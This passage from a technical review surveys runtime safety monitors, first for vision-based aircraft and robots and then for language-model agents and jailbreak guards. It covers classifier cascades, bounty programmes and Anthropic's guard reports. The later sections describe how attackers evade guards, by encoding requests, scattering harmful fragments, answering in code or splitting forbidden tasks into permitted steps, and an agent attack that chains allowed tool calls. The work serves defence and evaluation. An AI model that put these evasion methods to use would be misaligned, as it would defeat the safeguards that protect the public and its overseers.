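| Newark | No | 98.1 / 98.8 | 98.7 / 99.3 | 89.0 / 91.1 | 84.8 / 88.6 |
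| San Francisco | No | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 72.3 / 70.1 | 67.0 / 64.8 |

Before recalibration, recall was below 99.5% in five of the ten cases. Three of these were on runways from the training data, where only the time of day was new. At Newark under a clear sky, the monitor missed 1.9% of failures, almost four times the intended 0.5%. With 40,000 calibration images, the random choice of images would normally shift recall by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

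At San Francisco the monitor caught almost every failure but raised many false alarms. With recall at 99.9%, nearly all of its errors must be false alarms, and they make up about 28% of all images under a clear sky. If a quarter of the images there were failures, the false-positive rate would be about 37%. So the same monitor with the same threshold missed too many failures at one new airport and raised too many false alarms at the other, and neither problem is visible in its average recall of 99.2% over all ten cases.

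These results are consistent with the proof, which assumes exchangeable images, because images from a new runway are not exchangeable with images from old ones. More images of the same three runways would not help much. Images of one runway are so alike that Dario and colleagues, in their work on landing, assigned whole runways to either training or validation, with 22 in one group and five in the other. Developers could extend the ranking argument to an unfamiliar runway only by treating runways as the exchangeable units and calibrating on one failure from each. A guarantee of 99.5% would then require at least 199 runways.

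At Newark under a clear sky, recalibration raised recall from 98.1% to 98.7%, still below the target, and lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.8%. At San Francisco, where recall was already high, it only added false alarms. A single threshold for a mixture of conditions can reach the target on average and still miss it on a particular runway. Recalibrating also requires labelled failures from the new site, so developers must first compute a failure map of that site. Methods that adjust the threshold during use need labels as well.

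Lowering the threshold does little to catch a kind of failure that the classifier has never learned to recognise. Yellow lines on one test runway caused the camera network to fail. No training runway had yellow lines, and the monitor predicted these failures poorly. The study doesn't report recall for them separately, and overall recall can be high even when the monitor misses them if most failures on a runway are of familiar kinds.

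The monitor's high recall seems to come mainly from the classifier rather than the conformal threshold. In an earlier version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) tested a similar classifier on the same five runways without conformal prediction, and its recall averaged about 93.5%. The 2024 classifier averaged 98.0% at a threshold of 0.5, and the conformal threshold added another 1.2 points. New labels and longer training probably account for most of the improvement, though the comparison is rough because the earlier version used a horizon of only eight seconds.

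Performance fell much further in a later study of an indoor robot. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) trained the same type of classifier to predict the robot's collisions. Its F1 score was 78.8 in the original building and 22.4 in a different one. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum here is 100.

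They also built a monitor from a written failure map. A model that reads images and text explained each recorded collision, and a second model sorted the explanations into types, such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. The monitor was a general-purpose model given this list and the robot's recent images. It scored 77.2 in the original building and 50.0 in the new one, compared with 67.4 and 40.5 without the list. The list added about ten points in each building, but even without it the general-purpose model did much better than the trained classifier in the new building.

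### Slowing down, and retraining the network

Chakraborty and colleagues then connected the monitor to a fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. At Grant County, this cut the failure set by 42%, from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%. The 2023 version, which used the same rule with a less sensitive monitor, cut it to 18.24%.

More than half of the failure set remained. An aircraft that starts at the very edge of the runway, facing outwards, has almost no time to slow down. The fallback also reduces speed gradually. At 25 images per second, ten seconds of uninterrupted alarms would only halve the speed, and a full stop would take 20 seconds. If the researchers measured the guarded aircraft over the same ten seconds as the unguarded one, some of the failures that disappeared from the map may happen later.

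The fallback that steers by GPS also shrank the failure set considerably. The simulated GPS supplied the true position and heading with a little random noise. An aircraft with such a signal could steer by it all the time, so this result reflects the quality of the GPS more than that of the monitor.

To repair the camera network itself, Chakraborty and colleagues labelled morning and night failure images from Grant County with the aircraft's true position and heading. They added several copies of these images to the original training data, so that retraining would correct the network's failures without making it worse on the original data. Retraining shrank the failure set by 20%. In 125 random runs at Atlanta, which had supplied none of the added images, the network's estimation error fell by 10%.

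Choosing new training data based on known failures seems to matter. Gupta and colleagues retrained their indoor robot on 40,000 extra examples from places that resembled its known failures, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of examples from all over the building reduced the rate only to 34%.

But the retrained taxiing network did worse than the old one from some starting states at Atlanta. It also still left the runway where a second runway merges from the right, a situation missing from the added images. The monitor learned from the old network's failures, so a developer who installs the retrained network has to recompute the failure map, relabel the images, and retrain and recalibrate the monitor.

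## Monitors that check the conditions under which tests were passed

The taxiing classifier learned to recognise views like those that had led to failure, so it did poorly on unfamiliar ones such as yellow lines. Developers can instead establish before release the conditions under which the system is safe, and build a monitor that raises an alarm when the system is about to leave them. In principle, such a monitor does not need an example of every failure, because anything outside the tested conditions counts as unsafe.

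### Learning the operational design domain

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. For a taxiing aircraft, it might include daylight, light rain and a clean runway. Experts usually write this description by hand early in development, when they cannot yet know what will confuse a neural network. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to learn the safe conditions from simulations instead:

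1. Define the possible environments, such as times of day, weather and starting positions, and how likely each is. Sample from them and simulate the whole system.
2. From each simulation, keep only the signals that the system can observe reliably in operation.
3. Cut these signals into short windows. Label each window by whether the system is safe a few steps later, so that an alarm leaves time for the fallback to act.
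4. Train a monitor to predict the label from the window.
5. Simulate the system with the monitor attached, and search for missed failures and false alarms.
6. Add these counterexamples to the training data, or add a signal that tells them apart from the other cases, and return to step 4. Stop when the error rate is acceptable.

For step 2, Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images, because the monitor is meant to check the network that reads them.

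The researchers tried the method on an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, using 500 simulations. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The first monitor, a decision tree, used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. But the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added a signal for skid marks and trained a second monitor. This monitor handed control to a stand-in for a human pilot after ten time steps on skid marks and switched back once the aircraft had passed them.

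Torfah and colleagues illustrate this with example runs but give no recall or false-positive rate. On a real aircraft, the skid-mark signal would have to come from a runway survey or another sensor. An earlier project had fixed the shadow problem by retraining the network on images from clear afternoons. A monitor learned from the old network would still raise alarms on those afternoons.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operating data. Each recorded state *i* gives a new state *x* a score *aᵢ(x)*, which is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined score is

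*a(x)* = 1 − (1 − *a₁(x)*) × (1 − *a₂(x)*) × … × (1 − *aₙ(x)*),

and *x* belongs to the domain if *a(x)* reaches a threshold. The researchers tested this on two experimental versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for which they knew the true domain. They set the threshold by conformal prediction to exclude about 10% of states like those in the recordings. Over 99% of the test states that the method accepted were in the true domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the test states in that domain for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings left large parts of the domain uncovered. The researchers also warn that the result shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If an unsafe condition is common in the recordings, the monitor will accept it.

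### Calculating which errors are harmless

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate what a camera-based neural network must do to keep a taxiing aircraft safe, then check during operation whether it does. They model only the controller and the aircraft's movement and let the network's estimates take any value, without analysing the network itself. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

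To make the calculation finite, they divide the taxiway into bands and the heading into three ranges. A program lists every situation the modelled aircraft can reach, marks those that break a rule, and works backwards to find the estimates that lead there. Removing these leaves the *weakest assumption*, *A*, which forbids nothing unnecessarily. If *M* is the controller and aircraft, and *N* is any camera and network, then

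*N* satisfies *A* if and only if *M* and *N* together obey the safety rules.

This version of *A* refers to the aircraft's true position, which is usually unavailable in operation. The monitor therefore uses a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. For some systems, no sequence of estimates satisfies the stricter version, because none is enough to guarantee safety.

Suppose there are three bands, and the aircraft starts in the middle one, pointing straight ahead. The network's estimate makes the controller turn right. In the model, the aircraft is now in the right-hand band and facing right, so going straight or turning further right would break a rule. The monitor therefore accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left, even if they are inaccurate. For example, it accepts an estimate that the aircraft is in the middle band and facing right, because the controller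 would still turn left despite the wrong position.

The monitor has seven internal states for three bands and 301 for 101 bands, where the calculation took 82 seconds. A separate model-checking program confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either rule. Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to predict how often the monitor would fire. Over a long enough run, the probability of at least one alarm approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In the model, the run ends at the alarm, but a real aircraft still has to stop without leaving the taxiway.

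Because the calculation does not involve the network, retraining the network can change how often the alarm sounds but cannot invalidate the guarantee. An error in the model of the aircraft is more serious, because the estimates-only monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from its known starting point and the commands it has received since. If a gust or a wet surface moves the real aircraft differently, the monitor will calculate the wrong position and may accept a dangerous estimate.

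### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety proof often depends on several assumptions that a running system can check only indirectly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) study a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. Their proof assumes that the vehicle's distance and heading are within a verified range, and that it moves as the model predicts. A stuck fin, for example, violates the second assumption. A monitor for each assumption outputs a confidence, *M₁* or *M₂*, that the assumption holds. The simplest estimate of the confidence that both hold is the product *M₁* × *M₂*.

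Suppose that *M₁* never differs from the true probability by more than *e₁*, and *M₂* by no more than *e₂*. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error of the product is at most the larger of 4*e₁e₂* and

√(Var(*M₁*) × Var(*M₂*)) + *e₁* + *e₂* + *e₁e₂*,

where Var is the variance of a monitor's output. If both errors are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, the bound is about 0.14. The proof has three further conditions. For any given value of the product, the two assumptions must hold or fail independently. Once a monitor's own output is known, the product must add no information about its assumption. And knowing the product must not increase the variance of either output.

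For a safety decision, overconfidence matters more than average error. If the product of the two confidences is 0.9, each confidence is at least 0.9. With errors of at most 0.05, each assumption holds with a probability of at least 0.85, and both hold with a probability of at least 0.85², or about 72%. The system is safe whenever both hold, so 72% is also a lower bound on the probability of safety, well below the 90% estimate given by the product.

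Treating two assumptions as independent is riskier when safety requires only one of them to hold, such as when at least one of two sensors must work. If each sensor has a 90% chance of working, independence implies a 99% chance that at least one works. If the sensors always fail together because the same fog blinds both, the true chance is only 90%.

An alarm raised when an assumption fails can also be needless, because the system may stay safe anyway. When assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of cases, and a second system, a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, stayed safe in 18%. The product predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.82 for the vehicle, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors, and 0.78 for the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67. But in the worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the probability of safety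 by about 18 percentage points for both systems. Penalising overconfidence during calibration fixed this for the vehicle but hardly helped for the car.

### Adding rules and risk estimates from data

Engineers can also write safety conditions in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. In *Learning What to Monitor*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues describe a program that extends a pool of such rules using records of past failures. It replays each failure step by step. If a rule fires, the program tries to learn a new rule that would have fired earlier. If no rule fires before the failure, it learns one from the whole record. To find a rule, it starts with random candidates, combines and alters them over many generations, and favours those that separate the period before the failure from normal operation.

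In hard disk data, one rule fired when a disk reported many uncorrectable errors while its read error rate was below a certain level. From this alarm, the program learned an earlier warning sign, a count of uncorrectable sectors above 16.56. In a simulated chemical plant, the finished pool detected failures about ten hours early on average.

Each new rule has to stay below a maximum false-alarm rate on records of normal operation, but this does not limit the false-alarm rate of the whole pool. For example, twenty rules that each flag a different 1% of normal records would together flag 20%. The program also learns from a fixed dataset, and Brunello and colleagues leave updating the rules during operation to future work.

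A monitor can also estimate how likely a failure is within the next few steps. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *hidden Markov model*, in which a system moves at random between states that the monitor can detect only through noisy observations. The model is learned from simulations, which give a range for the probability of each move. The monitor then reports the highest risk that these ranges allow. When the probability that a vehicle enters the runway is between 0.1 and 0.4, for example, a landing aircraft's monitor would use 0.4 if that made a collision most likely. The learning program runs extra simulations of situations in which the highest and lowest risks are far apart.

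If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor that uses the true values. In a test with two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of cases, while the model with ranges almost never did. However, Skurka and colleagues prove only that the ranges converge to the true values given unlimited data and a model with the right states. When they withheld relevant variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, their monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. In a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every method they tried gave estimates that were far from ideal.

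### Conditions for language models and agents

All of these methods need a list of conditions that are sufficient for safety, observable in operation and correctly modelled. Open-ended language tasks rarely have such a list. The rule for the taxiing aircraft can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has a comparable rule for when help with debugging becomes help for an attacker. Restricting a chatbot to the topics that testers covered would not solve this, because harmless and harmful requests can share a topic.

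The argument is weaker for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools. Developers can specify which tools an agent may use, on what data and in what order. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built such a monitor for simulated military planning agents. In one scenario, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text, and then orders the aircraft to cross. Each step is allowed on its own, but a medical aircraft carrying ammunition may not cross the line under that marking.

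The monitor combines rules about places, timing and text. Before each tool call takes effect, it applies the call to a copy of the simulated world and checks the rules there. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and reports which kinds of rule were involved. Text rules that rely on guesswork can return only "presumably violated", and the operator decides whether that is enough to block a call.

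In each of two military domains, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without the monitor. When the monitor used all three kinds of rule and the stricter blocking policy, none succeeded, and it blocked no harmless runs. With only one or two kinds of rule, a substantial share of attacks still succeeded. In a separate test, missions in which the monitor blocked a call still reached a permissible outcome about four times in five.

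The rules still apply when a supplier updates the model, because they do not depend on its weights. However, they must cover every tool, and the records they check must be trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule about places, and a forged authorisation that satisfied another rule. Their text check is a fixed list of cue words, so a cargo list that describes ammunition in other words could pass. They suggest replacing it with a calibrated classifier, which developers would again have to train on examples.

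## Language-model guards built from red-team findings

A text classifier usually needs thousands of training examples, but a red team may supply only a few *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. To build a guard, developers have to produce the missing examples themselves, usually with another language model.

### One attack, a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. They therefore measured how well a developer can block a whole class of attacks after seeing one or a few of them succeed. They used six known strategies, such as encoding a request or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. Their best method works like this:

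1. Take one successful attack for each strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise how the attack works and write a similar one about a different harmful subject. Repeat this about 1,000 times per strategy.
3. Mix the results with harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
4. Fine-tune an *input guard* on the mixture. This is a small language model that classifies each prompt before the chatbot answers it.
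5. Reset the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as it did before.

Holding the refusal rate fixed matters because any guard can block more attacks if its threshold is lowered. At a fixed refusal rate, fewer attacks succeed only if the guard gets better at ranking dangerous prompts above harmless ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the updated guard on three chatbots, using harmful requests that were not in the training data. The success rate of new attacks that used the same six strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For unseen variants, which changed, for example, the spelling, encoding or framing, it fell by a factor of more than 15. If 24% of attacks had succeeded before, less than 0.1% of the new attacks and less than 1.6% of the unseen variants would succeed afterward.

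They compared five ways of using the same examples:

| Method | What the developer builds | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | A guard with further training on the attacks and variants | Largest reduction, on both the same strategies and unseen variants |
| Pattern rules | Text patterns that a language model writes and refines until they match the attacks but few harmless prompts | More than 15-fold reduction on the same strategies, much weaker on variants |
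| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise each prompt's content | Much weaker on variants |
| Guard with examples | A guard that receives the five most similar known attacks along with each prompt | Smaller loss on variants |
| Defensive text | A passage added to every user prompt to neutralise attacks | Sometimes better on variants than on the same strategies |

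Pattern rules probably lost so much on variants because they match characters, and the variants change the characters. A spam filter that looks for "free money" catches every message containing that phrase but misses "fr33 m0ney". An embedding captures more of the meaning, but it comes from a fixed, general-purpose model, so the classifier can use only the distinctions that model already makes. Fine-tuning changes how the guard processes a prompt, and the guard could already recognize many harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on any attacks.

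The fine-tuned guard also gained most from the generated variants. When it was trained without them, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the old strategies and the new variants. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same by repeating the original examples wherever they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from more varied examples. Replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest cut the remaining successful attacks by about 40%, though results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

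These results depend on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow. Anthropic described such an arrangement in a 2025 safeguards report, with fast classifiers that block content in real time and more powerful ones that search past conversations for jailbreaks. Detecting an attack afterwards helps little if a single answer can do great harm, and Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly for misuse that takes many exchanges.

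The benchmark is also easier than real use in two ways. Its variants were fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones until one gets past the updated guard. The harmless prompts used to measure refusals also came from the same collection as those used in training. Peng and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the fine-tuned guard refused so few of them. It might refuse more harmless prompts of another kind, such as questions from a chemistry course.

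### Training data from a written list

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method in which developers first write a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many prompts and answers for every entry, and the developers translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on this data to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. A fixed set of harmless queries, written by a contractor, helps limit false alarms.

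If red-team testers obtain a kind of harmful content that the list does not cover, the developers can add an entry and generate examples for it. If testers find a new disguise for content that the list already forbids, the developers can add it to the rewriting step, which applies it to every entry. Either way, they still have to retrain the classifiers and remeasure the operating point. Most of the training data remains artificial, and its quality depends on how closely Claude's examples match what users and attackers will write.

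Anthropic first tested a prototype of the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-month bounty programme, in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The prize was for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on all or most questions in a dangerous field, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version. On 10,000 artificial attacks, that version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

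The human testers had therefore attacked a stricter guard than the one Anthropic proposed to use, and the evidence that the two were similarly robust came from artificial attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The guard held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours in total, not much more than the participants in the bounty programme.

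Anthropic points out that the public test favoured attackers. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them after the first break.

### Checking an answer together with its question

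Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed a gap in this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others had the model answer in coded language. The output classifier received only the answer, which looked harmless without the question.

Attacks of this kind also make the model less capable, which limits how much an attacker gains. Cunningham and colleagues tried two that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. But they took the difference as a sign that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

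They replaced the input classifier and the output classifier with a single *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and the growing answer together every few *tokens* (words or parts of words), and can stop the answer midway. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training once it also received the answer, so the weakness had come more from the monitor's limited input than from its training. The guard cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now had to process the answers.

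In a new bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one (0.009 per thousand). Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the new design did so, and it took 100 hours.

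With so few findings, luck could explain the difference in rates. If both designs were equally hard to break and every query had the same chance of success, two or fewer of the 15 findings would involve the new design about a quarter of the time.

### Cascades

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a *cascade*. A cheap classifier checks everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first has flagged. If the first costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and the first passes on a share *r* of the traffic, the average cost is

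*c₁* + *r* × *c₂*.

In their first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c₂* set to 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of it. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so developers can set that stage's threshold low.

A harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second, though. If the first stage forwards 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade's recall is about 93%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise it above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming. A harmful exchange unlike any of those examples might never reach the better classifier.

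Their final version uses an activation probe as the first stage. The probe works on numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Training it is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those too, or at least to give them intermediate scores.

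Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. They then weight the training error at each position *t* by

*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*) / (the sum of exp(*z̄*) over all positions),

where *z̄ₜ* is the averaged score, which is higher when the text looks more harmful. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.75% of the weight. The probe can thus rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes any confident alarm very costly.

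The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never entered the training data, which avoided testing on near-copies of that data. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a separate classifier that uses many times as much compute. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

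The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the score is

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this guard on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a monitor records its alarms without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot have been much higher than that. The trial gives no estimate of recall, because nobody knew how many of the queries were harmful.

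An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for particular users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing because of its safeguards. Fable 5 has a different and deliberately stricter guard, but a biologist using any of these models will see far more false alarms than the average user.

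### How much a bounty programme can show

The table gives the results for all four designs. Costs are relative to the first.

| Design | Guarded model | High-risk findings | Queries by red teamers | Cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
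| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Together, the three newer designs had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, a rate so far below the old one that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence that checking the whole exchange helps, but the counts are too small to rank the three designs against each other.

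The guard was not the only difference between the tests. The first design protected an older model than the others, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. From the test of the two-stage cascade onward, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks. They also gave the testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which improved the submissions. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, in which case the newer guards are somewhat better than their rates suggest.

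Dividing by the number of queries corrects only roughly for effort, because one tester may use a script to send thousands of nearly identical prompts while another spends a day writing ten. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were just using the free access. A guard that refuses less often therefore has fewer queries counted, which makes its rate of findings look higher.

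Bounty programmes also miss some of the most capable attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automated search later defeated the final version too, getting past the deployed classifiers on all three models they protected, including Sonnet 4.5, with almost no loss of the models' abilities.

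A bounty programme that finds nothing shows that a particular group of people, under particular rules, did not break the guard in the time they had. This is better evidence of how much work an attack takes than of the share of attacks the guard will stop. A programme's findings are often more useful than its success rate. For example, the coded answers that led to the exchange classifier came from attackers, not from artificial test data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests can fit their guard to those tests. They also found that ordinary software bugs around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, which testing the classifier alone would not reveal.

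### The same process in 2026

After Amazon's researchers reported a bypass for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic put rapid response into practice by training a classifier against the technique in under three weeks. Peng and colleagues had held the refusal rate fixed, but Anthropic accepted more false alarms during routine coding and debugging to block the bypass quickly.

Fable 5's guard also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the guard reaches content in this margin, and Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported by that time as this minor kind. Narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful behaviour are more serious, and universal ones are the most serious. To decide which findings need an urgent response, Anthropic proposed rating each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do,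 how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes how the company now trains its guard against cyberattacks. The developers collected exchanges that break the rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then repeatedly added attacks written by automated red teamers, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these enable the most widespread abuse. The resulting guard is again a cascade, in which a probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, and the two together decide whether to block it.

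The probe here screens for a topic, as OpenAI's fast classifiers do, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' first stage screens for signs of a jailbreak. Attackers may find the topic of a long technical task harder to hide than their intention, but screening by topic sends much more harmless traffic to the second stage.

The new guard flagged every request in Anthropic's collection of harmful cybersecurity requests. A test that a guard passes perfectly can't show whether the next guard is better, so Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that adapts. The attacker can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model, learns which were blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 had, while blocking far fewer requests for purely defensive programming.

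Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tests AI systems, also attacked the guard, spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work and that in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each acceptable. In four of those ten, the testers got a working attack, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

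The guard had no access to the overall aim in those ten cases, but it blocked requests that stated the aim. Its designers had already moved from checking answers alone to checking whole exchanges, but the harm in these cases became visible only across several exchanges. Some of those were in separate conversations, and some were with another company's model or a different version of the same model. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor could catch the medical flight, which was also a series of permissible steps, because it kept a record of the simulated world. A chatbot's guard has no comparable record of what a user does elsewhere.

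Developers also have to decide how long to keep a wide safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes its own wider margin as temporary and says it will be reduced as the classifiers produce fewer false alarms. For people whose work the guard would block, Anthropic offers the same model under another name. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as a single underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

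## Trust scores and alarm thresholds when failures are rare

Developers can use a monitor's score to trigger a guard or use it directly, for example to decide which answers a person should check first. Both uses require a score that ranks failures above successes. They also require knowing how common failures are after release, because the probability of failure at a given score depends on that rate.

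### Turning test results into a score

Most image classifiers produce a simple trust score. Their last step, called *softmax*, turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability is used as the network's confidence in its answer. But networks can be wrong with high confidence, so researchers have looked for scores that use labelled examples instead.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed an early one and called it simply the trust score:

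1. In each class, discard the training examples that lie far from the others, since they may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "dog", but the nearest dog in the training data is at distance 6 and the nearest cat at distance 2. The trust score is 2/6, or 0.33. A score this far below 1 is a warning that the label may be wrong.

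On five small datasets with three kinds of classifier, the trust score identified right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image datasets, the score helped little or not at all. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a low score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. This result is weaker than predicting errors, because some cases are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier often gets them wrong.

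The trust score needs labelled examples but no record of failures. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, did use failures. They ran a classifier on held-out images, noted which ones it got wrong, and converted every image into an embedding. For each class, they then found the flat boundary that best separates errors from successes. With the sign chosen so that higher means more dangerous, the score is

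*s(x)* = *w* · *e(x)* + *b*,

where *e(x)* is the embedding, *w* is the direction that leads from successes to errors, and *b* is a constant. The embeddings came from CLIP, a general-purpose model that places images and captions in the same space. The tested classifier's own embeddings worked less well, probably because it had memorised its few unusual training images.

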